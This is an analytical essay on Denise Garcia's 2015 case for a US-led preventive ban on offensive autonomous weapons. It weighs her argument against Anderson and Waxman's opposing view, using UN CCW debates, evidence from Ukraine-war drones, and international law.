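# Denise Garcia's "Killer Robots: Why the US Should Lead the Ban" (2015)

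## The article and the debate it entered

In *Killer Robots: Why the US Should Lead the Ban*, the political scientist Denise Garcia called on the United States to lead the United Nations towards a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. The article appeared in Global Policy in February 2015 (volume 6, issue 1, pages 57–63). Garcia wanted a preventive ban on offensive systems, which states would agree before the weapons were in wide use. Her main worry was that the weapons would spread to other states, tyrants and hostile armed groups, and she argued that Washington had only a "small window of opportunity" to stop this. She thought no other country was strong enough to take the lead.

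Garcia is a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University. She studies how states reach agreements to limit weapons, and a later book of hers draws on her years as a participant in the UN talks on autonomous weapons (Northeastern University, *Denise Garcia, Professor of Political Science and International Affairs*). She was writing as an advocate as well as a scholar, since she belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which described itself to the UN as a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (ICRAC, 2014).

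The 2015 article was Garcia's second to argue this thesis. Nine months earlier, in *The Case Against Killer Robots*, a piece for *Foreign Affairs*, Garcia (2014) had urged the United States to lead the drafting of an agreement to ban these weapons. *Killer Robots* (2014), a law review note, similarly recommended that the United States lead an international effort to restrict them, on the ground that it remained the dominant military and economic power and was better able than others to build them.

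### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman quote the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Garcia's longer abstract describes killer robots as "systems that can choose targets without further human intervention".

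Garcia's wording and the Pentagon's overlap almost entirely, but the Pentagon's requires the weapon to attack the target as well as pick it. A literal reading of Garcia's phrase would also include a machine that picks a target and then waits for a soldier to fire, though her references to automated killing suggest she did not mean it that way.

Anderson and Waxman describe a hypothetical small armed robot that scouts ahead of an infantry team. The first version detects an enemy weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to pull the trigger. The second fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. The third fires on its own and requires permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a set level. The Pentagon's definition covers the robot from the second version on, because a person no longer has to pull the trigger, even if an operator can still veto the shot.

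On that reading, autonomous weapons were already in service when Garcia wrote. Anderson and Waxman cite the American Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Israel's Iron Dome. Human operators switch these on and can override them, but the machine does the targeting because people cannot react fast enough to several incoming missiles at once. Yet in *Killer Robots*, an online essay published by Ethics & International Affairs in April 2015, Garcia wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an autonomous weapon, since Anderson and Waxman included missile shields while Garcia was thinking of machines that hunt people.

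This is why the word "offensive" matters so much in her proposal. A ban on offensive autonomous weapons would leave Phalanx and Patriot alone, so it is easier to propose to a government that relies on both. According to Garcia (2016), in *Future arms, technologies, and international law*, her allies in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the robot arms control committee favoured a total prohibition on delegating the decision to kill, even in defensive systems. The line between offence and defence may also not be easy to draw in hardware. Fighter aircraft, as Anderson and Waxman point out, both fight other aircraft and attack the ground, so automation that designers add for speed in air combat may carry over to weapons aimed at ground targets.

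Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous under either definition, because a pilot flies the aircraft from a distance and a human controller fires the weapon in real time. By Anderson and Waxman's count, nearly one in three US Air Force aircraft was remotely piloted by 2013, though many of those were tiny surveillance craft. Garcia treats the spread of drones as an indication of how autonomous weapons would spread. In the Foreign Affairs piece, she had called armed drones "precursors" and said that the Pentagon envisioned gradually reducing human control over unmanned weapons until people were out of the loop altogether by 2036. A year before that piece, Anderson and Waxman wrote that they knew of no plans to remove humans from the decision to fire from unmanned aircraft.

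### How the issue reached the United Nations

The Pentagon's directive came out in the same month as *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report. In *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham (2014) calls *Losing Humanity* the first in-depth report by a non-profit organisation on the dangers of fully autonomous weapons. Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson and Waxman quoted the coalition's demand for "urgent action to preemptively ban" such weapons and argued against it.

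Also in April 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, submitted a report to the UN. He asked for a moratorium, a more modest step than a ban. When he presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May, 20 states responded. Several of them, including the United States, wanted a different body, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to take up the subject.

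The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts or prohibits particular weapons through protocols attached to a framework convention. In mid-2015 it had 121 member states and five protocols. Campaigners often cited Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded them. The members meet each year in Geneva to decide what to work on. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. In November 2013 they agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the CCW's term for killer robots.

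The CCW decides by consensus, so the United States could block a ban, which makes its position important to a plan like Garcia's. But American support would not be enough to secure a ban, because Russia or any other member could also block it.

Delegates to the informal meeting of experts could discuss the subject but had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the chair reported on the discussion under his own responsibility. In a second *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015) described how the campaign hoped the talks would move to a formal Group of Governmental Experts and then to the CCW's review conference in late 2016, where the members might agree to negotiate a sixth protocol.

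Eighty-seven states took part in the first meeting, on 13–16 May 2014. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. Many more spoke in favour of "meaningful human control", a term coined by the British group Article 36. In Garcia's April 2015 essay, this standard has three parts: the attacker has full information about the target area and the aims of the mission, a person deliberates before lethal action, and somebody is accountable for each attack. Ninety states took part in the second meeting, on 13–17 April 2015, where Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine called for a ban. No government at either meeting said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons.

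### What the United States told the two meetings

Garcia's article came out between these meetings, after the American delegation had taken a position against hers. Stephen Townley, the State Department official who led the delegation in 2014, complained that the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" still made people think of a humanoid machine picking targets in a crowded city. He said delegates should consider where the technology was likely to go and leave aside "images from popular culture". US officials called talk of a ban "premature", according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. They also objected to the idea that weapons make decisions, arguing that people set the criteria and the machine matches what its sensors detect against them.

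In April 2015, the U.S. Delegation again called it "premature" to decide where the talks should lead, in its *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), delivered by Michael Meier. Meier excluded remotely piloted aircraft and all existing weapons from the discussion, which in effect excluded Phalanx and Patriot. The 2012 directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons. It sets technical criteria and requires senior officials to approve any proposal to develop one, in addition to the Pentagon's normal procurement rules. These requirements are meant to reduce the risk of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

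That last phrase was the American alternative to "meaningful human control." The delegation thought the campaigners' term was ambiguous and could be read too narrowly, since people also exercise judgment when they design, test and buy a weapon. In practice, a commander who launches a well-tested autonomous weapon into a suitable area could meet the American standard, whereas the campaigners' standard would require an informed human decision about each attack.

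During the week, US delegates also said that autonomous weapons might act as a force multiplier, reduce risks to people in dangerous environments, or help in peacekeeping. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) adds that any use would have to comply with applicable law, including human rights law for policing and border control. According to Wareham, only the United States and Israel explicitly said they were keeping the option of acquiring such weapons. Wareham was a campaigner reporting on an opponent, but the delegation's own text is consistent with this account. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to acquire the weapons, but they did not support a ban.

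The Americans did offer to lead on a smaller step, a document about weapons reviews, which are the legal checks a state makes on a new weapon before fielding it. They proposed that the CCW's members agree on the document in November 2015. It could be a set of best practices or a political declaration. It would not endorse autonomous weapons, and discussion of other questions would continue.

### The opposing case

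This proposal closely resembles what Anderson and Waxman had recommended two years before. Their paper, published by Stanford's Hoover Institution in April 2013, is the leading case against a ban. They argue that automation in weapons will come gradually and inevitably, that a treaty would fail to bind the states that most need to be bound, and that it could block technology that makes attacks more precise and spares civilians. Instead of a treaty, they want shared codes of conduct and weapons reviews under existing law, and they want the United States to be more open about its own practices in order to influence those of other states. Waxman, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, spoke at the 2014 Geneva meeting. Before the 2015 meeting, the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* took a blunter position, urging Washington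 to attend and make clear that it would accept neither a ban nor a moratorium.

Garcia knew the Hoover paper more than a year before the Global Policy article came out. Her 2016 article cites it for the view that existing legal frameworks are sufficient in principle, and the footnote gives November 2013 as the date she consulted it. Both sides expect autonomous weapons to spread, including to actors with few scruples, and both want the United States to act early, before practices become established. They disagree about whether it should lead a ban.

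### Garcia's argument step by step

The premises below come from the two abstracts that accompany the 2015 article. The shorter abstract covers proliferation and the shrinking time left to act, and the longer one covers military advantage, law and American leadership. Garcia's other writings from 2014 to 2016 give fuller reasons for some of these claims, but they do not always make the same distinctions.

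Premises 1 to 3 support the first part of the conclusion, that there should be a ban. Premises 4 and 5 support the second, that the United States should lead it, and soon. A reader can accept the case for a ban but doubt that it needs the United States, or that the United States would ever agree to it. The abstracts also omit a step in the argument. A country may be strong enough to lead without leading being in its interest, and a government that has just called a ban premature would want to know why a ban would make the country safer.

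1. Autonomous weapons will spread to other states and also to "hostile non-state actors, or tyrants", and the spread of drones gives cause for worry about how this will go.
2. They do not appear to offer advantages in modern warfare that a military could use in compliance with international law.
3. Four branches of international law (state responsibility, the use of force, international humanitarian law and human rights law) have historically served to constrain violence in war, and together they point towards restraint here.
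4. The United States is the only country in a strong enough position to lead.
5. The time to act is short, because a ban has to come before the weapons proliferate.
6. Therefore the United States should take the lead at the United Nations in securing a preventive ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as a first step towards regulating other robotics that could destabilise international security.

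## Would a ban make the United States safer?

Garcia's security argument is, in effect, that the United States would lose more from the spread of autonomous weapons than it could gain from owning them. If she is right, even a government unmoved by the humanitarian case has a reason to want a ban. The argument works only if the weapons would reach people Washington fears, would be of little use to a law-abiding army, and can still be stopped. The war in Ukraine has since produced evidence on each point.

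### Spread

Garcia's drone figures in the Foreign Affairs piece come from the US Government Accountability Office, which counted 76 countries with some form of drone in 2012 and 16 with armed ones. China exhibited 27 armed models that year. Garcia attributed the spread of drones mostly to the commercial interests of defence contractors and governments, who in her view gave little thought to the strategic risks.

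The number of countries with drones is a weaker measure now than it was in 2015, because a state with a few surveillance drones counts the same as one that fights with drones every day. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95%. That figure covers all drones, including those a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it measures how heavily the war relies on drones, not how autonomous they are.

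Anderson and Waxman also expected the weapons to spread, but they thought American restraint would do little to prevent this because other states were developing the same automation and civilian industry was spreading it. They called it a "dangerous mistake" to believe that the United States could contain these capabilities by giving them up.

Parts found in recent Russian drones support these claims. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by the New York Times, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, in drones of this type. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Other Russian guidance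 systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer popular with hobbyists, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, had instead predicted that the weapons would be complex, expensive and dependent on a strong military-industrial base, so that only a handful of states could build them. He based this on Aegis, the computerised system that defends American warships, and the prediction still looks sound for systems like it. It was wrong about the cheap drones that arrived first. The remark in his earlier paper with Waxman that "autonomous and unlawful is easy" was closer to what happened.

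Garcia was right about the spread, but the form it has taken makes a ban less useful against some of the people she worried about. Armed groups do not sign treaties, and no treaty can keep a $100 computer away from them. A ban could still stop governments from perfecting such weapons, building them in bulk and selling them. That matters because a group that buys a finished weapon needs no engineers. But the supply of finished weapons is also hard to cut off. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones were operating in Libya in 2020, when the country was under a complete UN arms embargo.

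In a 2015 speech to CCW delegates, Russell explained more fully why the spread of these weapons should worry the strongest military power in particular, arguing from national self-interest rather than morality. A weapon that needs no operator can be small and cheap, and one person can launch any number of them at once. Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a shipping container with a million of them inside. This would be a weapon of mass destruction that weak states could afford. Russell compared it to biological weapons, which Richard Nixon renounced unilaterally in 1969 after concluding that they would eventually make the United States less secure.

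The Nixon precedent offers a reason for the leading power to want the weapons gone, which Garcia's abstracts do not. But that reason depends on a scenario that Russell admits is speculative. The two best-described attacks by autonomous drones so far involved only ten aircraft and about six.

### Military advantage

Garcia meant advantage within the law when she called the potential for advantage "unpromising", so a weapon that wins by ignoring civilians does not contradict her claim.

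Anderson and Waxman saw advantages beyond the quick reactions missile shields need. A weapon that doesn't need a radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals. They also expected that somebody, perhaps in Russia or China, would build a crude weapon that shoots at whatever is shooting, without regard for civilians. Other armies would then need defences fast enough to counter it.

The war in Ukraine has been the hardest test of the point about jamming. An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot and receives commands back, and jamming these signals can make it miss or crash. One remedy is to give the drone enough onboard computing to finish the attack alone.

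Garcia allowed that removing the operator might solve some of the problems of jamming and hacking, in a passage of the Foreign Affairs piece that appears in Afflictor's *Wars Fought By Killer Robots Are No Longer Hypothetical*. But she argued that it "wouldn't help if a killer robot were successfully hacked" and turned against its own country, and that different countries' software might interact erratically. She repeated these points in Global Challenges' *Welcome to the World of Killer Robots* (2019). Hacking poses some risk to a large aircraft that returns to base, where an intruder might tamper with its software, but much less to a cheap one-way drone without an antenna, because a hacker can't connect to it in flight.

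Most of the autonomy on the battlefield is partial. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026 the two armies used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target its operator has already chosen. A drone that does only this is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can do more. Its software picks out a particular target from a database, locks on and guides the drone in, with or without a pilot and even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). But УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

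Partial autonomy seems to be very useful in combat. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to 20–30 minutes (Dubovyk, *CIA Director*, 2026), though his figure does not separate drones that choose their own targets from drones that do not. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates of up to 95% for interceptor drones with AI assistance, and credits interceptors with nearly 30% of aerial kills. Garcia's ban would not cover interceptors, because they are defensive. Anderson and Waxman thought armies would need this kind of system against an enemy's unlawful weapons, but that argument is weaker against Garcia than against campaigners who want a total prohibition.

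Reports of fully autonomous attacks are much rarer, and the evidence for them is uneven. Russell counts the Kargu drones in Libya as a case, but the UN phrase he quotes, "hunted down and remotely engaged", leaves open whether an operator approved each attack. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the first case four years later, to 2024. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the magazine about a test that year near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters flew to an area to destroy whatever they found there. Nobody could watch, so operators sent other drones afterwards, which found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and his company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

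The Zaporizhzhia attack left better evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that flew together sent out no radio signals. One computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of target it could recognise. They believe that an operator sets a destination, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks an object there to hit, such as a propane tank. These findings come from one side in the war, though New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones.

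The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the three deaths as the first that Ukraine has documented from such a system. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, and others in the attack failed to go off. In the latest case, on 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that guide themselves. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can select targets without an operator, but she does not say that these did.

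A truck and a couple of soldiers is a poor result for ten drones, so Garcia's word "unpromising" has so far been accurate for offensive weapons that choose their own targets. Yet both armies keep testing them, Russia in Zaporizhzhia since May and Ukraine in occupied Crimea. Russell explains why a high failure rate need not deter them. A self-driving car must not make mistakes, but a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can always send three. If the failures are independent, all three fail less than 1% of the time.

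### The arms race

Anderson and Waxman's point about American abstention does not fully answer Garcia's proposal, because she wanted a treaty that would also bind America's rivals. Whether it would make the United States safer depends on whether those rivals would comply. A simple game between two states helps show where the two sides disagree. Each state chooses to restrain itself or to arm with autonomous weapons, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and do not come from Garcia or her critics. Higher numbers are better, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

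| A state's own choice | Payoff if its rival restrains itself | Payoff if its rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Arm | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If both states arm, neither is ahead and both have paid for the weapons, so each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. A state that holds back while its rival arms gets 0. The disagreement is over the payoff for a state that arms while its rival holds back.

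Suppose a state gets 2 if it arms while its rival holds back. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should do the same, because mutual restraint gives it 3. If it expects its rival to arm, it should arm too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. A treaty helps by giving each side grounds to expect restraint. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply.

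Now suppose that arming alone is worth 4. Each state then does better by arming, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or arms (1 against 0). Both arm and end up with 1, although each would have preferred the 3 it would get if both held back. A treaty does not change this unless it changes the payoffs.

Garcia's premises imply the lower number. If the weapons bring no advantage that a law-abiding military can use, and building them hastens their spread to enemies, the United States gains little from being the only country with them. Anderson and Waxman assume the higher number for the states that matter most, expecting a ban to have "little traction among those most likely to develop and use them". Their argument holds if there is even one such state. If the United States values arming alone at 2 but Russia values it at 4, Russia arms anyway and the best American reply is to arm as well.

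Verification would reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose that inspectors sometimes catch a cheat early enough for the other side to arm too, so that the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. If they do this half the time, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the treaty. With these numbers, any chance of early detection above one in three is enough to make cheating the worse choice. The two states would still need some reason to trust each other at first, but once they did, neither would gain by breaking the treaty.

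A ban would be hard to verify because the banned feature is largely software. An inspector may see no difference between a drone that needs a pilot and one that can also fly without one. The Ukrainian experts could tell from wreckage what the Zaporizhzhia drones were because the drones had no antennas and the Russians had left a computer unencrypted. Anderson warned that states could sign a treaty and continue developing the weapons in secret. Widespread use in a war would be easier to detect, but by then a state that cheated would already have the weapons.

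A state whose rival is already arming does best to arm under either number, so the race between Russia and Ukraine does not prove that Anderson and Waxman were right about the payoffs. Ukraine has also kept some restraints. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, even though its forces are testing drones that select their own.

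### Timing

Garcia wrote of a "small window of opportunity" in 2015 and used the same phrase four years later in the Global Challenges article, so a government cannot infer much from it about how long it has to act.

Anderson thought the hurry was misplaced because autonomous weapons were still "merely hypothetical" in 2016, while states had already used cyber weapons, which were spreading fast. Cyber weapons could also do more damage, since some copy themselves and they can reach power grids and water systems far from any battlefield. Yet no comparable campaign was demanding a treaty against them. Anderson guessed that this was partly because many states could build cyber weapons and wanted to keep them, whereas only a few could hope to build autonomous weapons soon, and the rest were happy to see those few restrained. Another possible reason was that a weapon is easier to condemn in the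 abstract, before defence ministries have had to work out what they would be giving up. Anderson concluded that useful rules would have to come from experience with real systems, and that treaty talks were premature "by many years".

This explanation gives Garcia a good reply. If governments will not discuss giving up weapons they already have, they should ban a weapon before they acquire it, and the neglect of cyber weapons is an example of what happens when they wait. Anderson's worry about drafting is harder to answer. Negotiators writing a treaty in 2016 would have had to decide whether a person who picks the petrol station, but not the propane tank, has chosen the target, and they had little experience to guide them.

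Forecasts of when autonomous weapons would arrive differed widely. Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates spoke of 20 to 30 years, while colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". In 2017 the Russian ambassador told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, although a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu earlier that year. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, autonomous drones killed soldiers nine years after Garcia's article, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia came two years after that. Russell thought the component technologies were all available by 2015, so the delay may have been due more to the lack of a war that called for such weapons than to any technical obstacle.

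Garcia therefore had the stronger argument about timing, although the time available to act was closer to a decade, longer than her urgency suggested. Anderson was right that there was little to regulate in 2016, but waiting for experience with real weapons meant waiting until armies had begun to use them. Even Anderson and Waxman had called a wait-and-see approach "shortsighted" in 2013, though they did not want a treaty.

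In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) writes that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", but thinks that one with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. A ban agreed now would still come before the weapons were in wide use, but its supporters would have to persuade two armies in the middle of a war to give up weapons they are already testing.

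## Does existing law already point to a ban?

Garcia's other argument is that four existing branches of law favour restraint. The longer abstract of the 2015 article lists the branches but does not explain how each applies. The details below therefore come from her 2016 article in the European Journal of International Security, and she may have put some points differently in 2015. In the later article she adds a fifth branch, the "law of the commons", which she applies mainly to cyberspace.

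Garcia does not claim that any of this law already prohibits autonomous weapons. In 2016 she wrote that current law "is not enough for autonomous systems" and that the surest path was a new treaty. Human Rights Watch had gone further in 2012, suggesting that such weapons could not comply with existing law. If that is right, an honest weapons review would reject all of them, and a ban would mainly reinforce the law. If some can comply, supporters of a ban need another reason to prohibit those.

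### State responsibility

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and it may then owe reparations. Garcia worries that it will be hard to establish who must answer for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, because no human takes the final decision to attack. She calls this a "responsibility vacuum".

The rule as Garcia states it does not seem to leave a gap in accountability, because it does not depend on finding a guilty person. If an army launches a weapon that hits a hospital, the state is responsible whether a soldier or a program selected the target. Anonymity is a more serious problem, because investigators may struggle to trace a drone to whoever launched it.

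The gap is wider in criminal law, which deals with individuals. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a rebuttal of 16 arguments against a ban, considers who might stand trial. A machine cannot be criminally responsible, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. A commander who never ordered the attack is not directly responsible for it. Commanders can also be liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, but a malfunction is not a crime and a robot cannot be punished. Programmers would be criminally responsible only if they meant the weapon to commit crimes. Victims could try suing, but the US government is presumptively immune, and so are contractors who build a weapon to its specifications.

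Anderson and Waxman reply that people would still be liable for grossly improper decisions to design or deploy a weapon, and that the computer code would preserve a record of the programmers' value judgments. They also think that critics put too much faith in criminal trials, and that the laws of war work best when responsibility falls on a warring side as a whole, through the way it plans operations, writes rules of engagement and reviews its weapons. They would not give up a weapon that harms fewer people just to ensure that there is always a person to blame.

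This is a good answer for countries that take weapons reviews seriously. In the 1990s, for example, Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) notes that the United States and Israel have long had formal reviews, even though neither has joined the protocol that requires them. But Garcia points out that only a handful of states carry out reviews regularly. Elsewhere, the state would still be responsible after an unlawful attack, but little would stop a bad weapon from reaching the battlefield.

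### The use of force

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Garcia fears that autonomous weapons will make governments more willing to break this rule by letting them attack without risking their own soldiers. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also warned in a joint appeal in October 2023 that the weapons "may lower the threshold for engaging in conflicts" by making war seem less risky.

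Anderson and Waxman consider this objection "morally and practically misconceived". They argue that withholding a weapon that would spare soldiers or civilians, in order to make politicians more reluctant to go to war, amounts to holding those people hostage. The same objection would count against high-altitude bombing and remotely piloted drones. They add that force is sometimes necessary to stop aggression or atrocities, and that politics and diplomacy affect the amount of war far more than the choice of weapons does.

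The hostage argument assumes that the number of wars stays roughly the same. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half, and many of the victims would die in wars that would not otherwise have happened. Neither Garcia nor her opponents estimate the size of either effect.

Even if Garcia is right that killer robots would lower the threshold for using force, the UN Charter does not prohibit them. Its rules govern the decision to use force, so an invasion by robots is illegal for the same reason as an invasion by tanks. Her argument about the threshold is a policy reason for a new treaty.

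### Humanitarian law

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war and includes the rules of distinction and proportionality. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

Garcia doubts that a machine could apply either rule. She argues that sensors are defective, that "non-combatant" is hard to translate into software, and that proportionality is "probably unworkable" for a machine because it requires subjective judgment in changing conditions. In her April 2015 essay, she gives the example of a robot that mistakes a small child pointing a toy for a kneeling soldier pointing a gun. Human Rights Watch adds that whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the moment of the strike, but a commander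 who launches an autonomous weapon has to rely on a forecast of how it will behave later.

Her opponents separate the legality of a weapon from the legality of its use. Anderson and colleagues list three grounds on which a weapon is illegal in itself: it cannot be aimed at a specific target, it inherently causes unnecessary suffering, or its effects cannot be controlled, as with a released virus. Autonomy alone meets none of these, so the remaining question is whether a particular machine can be used lawfully in a particular place. A weapon might be unlawful to use in street fighting but lawful to use against a submarine.

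The share of a weapon's targets who are civilians depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon recognises 95% of combatants and mistakes 5% of civilians for combatants. Among 2,000 people at a front line, of whom 1,800 are combatants, it marks 1,710 combatants and 10 civilians as targets. Among 2,000 people in a town where only 100 are combatants, the same weapon marks 95 combatants and 95 civilians, so half of its targets are civilians.

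The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armies have used autonomous weapons against targets including missiles, radars and warships, generally with no civilians around and often under human supervision. It warns that these limits are loosening.

Anderson and Waxman admit that proportionality is harder. A machine would have to estimate an attack's civilian harm and military advantage, then decide whether the harm was "excessive" relative to the advantage. These are different kinds of quantities, and lawyers have no accepted formula for comparing them. In 2013, Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from building a machine that could make this judgment in crowded places. But they saw no basis for saying that machines never could, and they noted that human soldiers also misjudge, often out of fear, panic or vengeance.

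Human Rights Watch replies that emotions restrain soldiers too. Most people are reluctant to kill, and troops may refuse an order to fire on their own people. Better technology would not remove this concern, because a more reliable machine would also carry out an unlawful order more reliably. Anderson and colleagues counter that much of the law of war exists because soldiers' emotions so often lead them to do harm. Both are true, and which matters more probably depends on whether frightened soldiers or the people giving them orders pose the greater danger to civilians.

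### Human rights law

Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and Garcia expects most future weapons to be used outside it, particularly in policing. Human rights law applies there. It protects everyone's right to life, which states may not suspend even in an emergency. Human Rights Watch explains that police may kill only as a last resort, when necessary to protect life, and with force proportionate to the threat.

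This is a harder test for a machine than distinction. In war, a soldier may generally shoot someone for being an enemy combatant. A police officer has to judge what a person is doing at that moment and whether anything short of killing would stop it. Software that sorts people into categories does not make those judgments, however accurate the sorting is.

Anderson and Waxman wrote about war, not policing. But human rights law adds less to Garcia's case in wartime. Human Rights Watch accepts that an arbitrary killing in war is one that violates humanitarian law, so the legal question again depends on distinction and proportionality.

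Garcia objects to governments using armed drones to kill people in countries where there is no war, but she finds nothing inherently illegal about the drones themselves. By the same reasoning, human rights law would rule out autonomous weapons for most policing without making every such weapon illegal.

### May a machine that obeys the law decide to kill?

Garcia would still object if engineers solved all these problems. In her April 2015 essay, she accepts that programmers may one day build the law into a weapon's algorithms, but says "even that will not be good enough", because moral discernment is a human trait that nobody can program. In her 2016 article, she makes this a legal objection, arguing that a machine able to follow humanitarian law would still violate other international law.

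The Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions, is the existing rule that comes closest to supporting Garcia. Under the clause, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war when no treaty covers a case. Lawyers disagree about its force. Human Rights Watch argues that humanity and conscience are independent standards for judging a new weapon, or at least guides to interpreting other rules. Critics see the clause as a failsafe for rare gaps in the law.

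Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey as evidence of public conscience. The survey covered 1,002 people from 54 countries, an average of fewer than 19 per country, and 56% opposed developing and using the weapons. In a 2013 American survey, 68% of those with a view were opposed, as were 73% of active-duty military personnel. These majorities are weak grounds for declaring a weapon illegal, particularly one that most respondents had never seen in use.

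The clause has had more success as an argument for new law. Experts invoked it before states banned blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch says shared horror at the weapon helped produce that ban, even though there was no consensus that existing principles made the weapon unlawful. Garcia needs only this weaker use of the clause because she wants a treaty. The comparison with lasers is imperfect, though, because people were horrified by the injury, and a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine fires it.

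Campaigners use the idea of meaningful human control to try to turn the moral objection into a rule. Garcia links two of its three requirements to existing principles. She connects full information for the attacker to the duty to take precautions in attack, and accountability to the need to attribute each attack to someone. She names no such principle for the third requirement, that a person deliberate before lethal action. This is the requirement that a machine would fail even if it obeyed the law perfectly, so it is where a treaty would add most to existing law.

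Anderson and colleagues object that the standard does not draw a clear line. An operator with a veto may have too little time or information to use it, which makes the weapon autonomous in practice. It is also not obvious what counts as a lethal decision when the target is a tank with soldiers inside.

Their more basic disagreement is about whether deliberation matters for its own sake. Anderson and Waxman argue that a weapon must be able to comply with the laws of war, and that how consistently it does so matters morally more than whether the "package" is a machine or a human. They expect that people who come to trust driverless cars and robot surgeons will want the same technology in war, and may even think it wrong not to use it.

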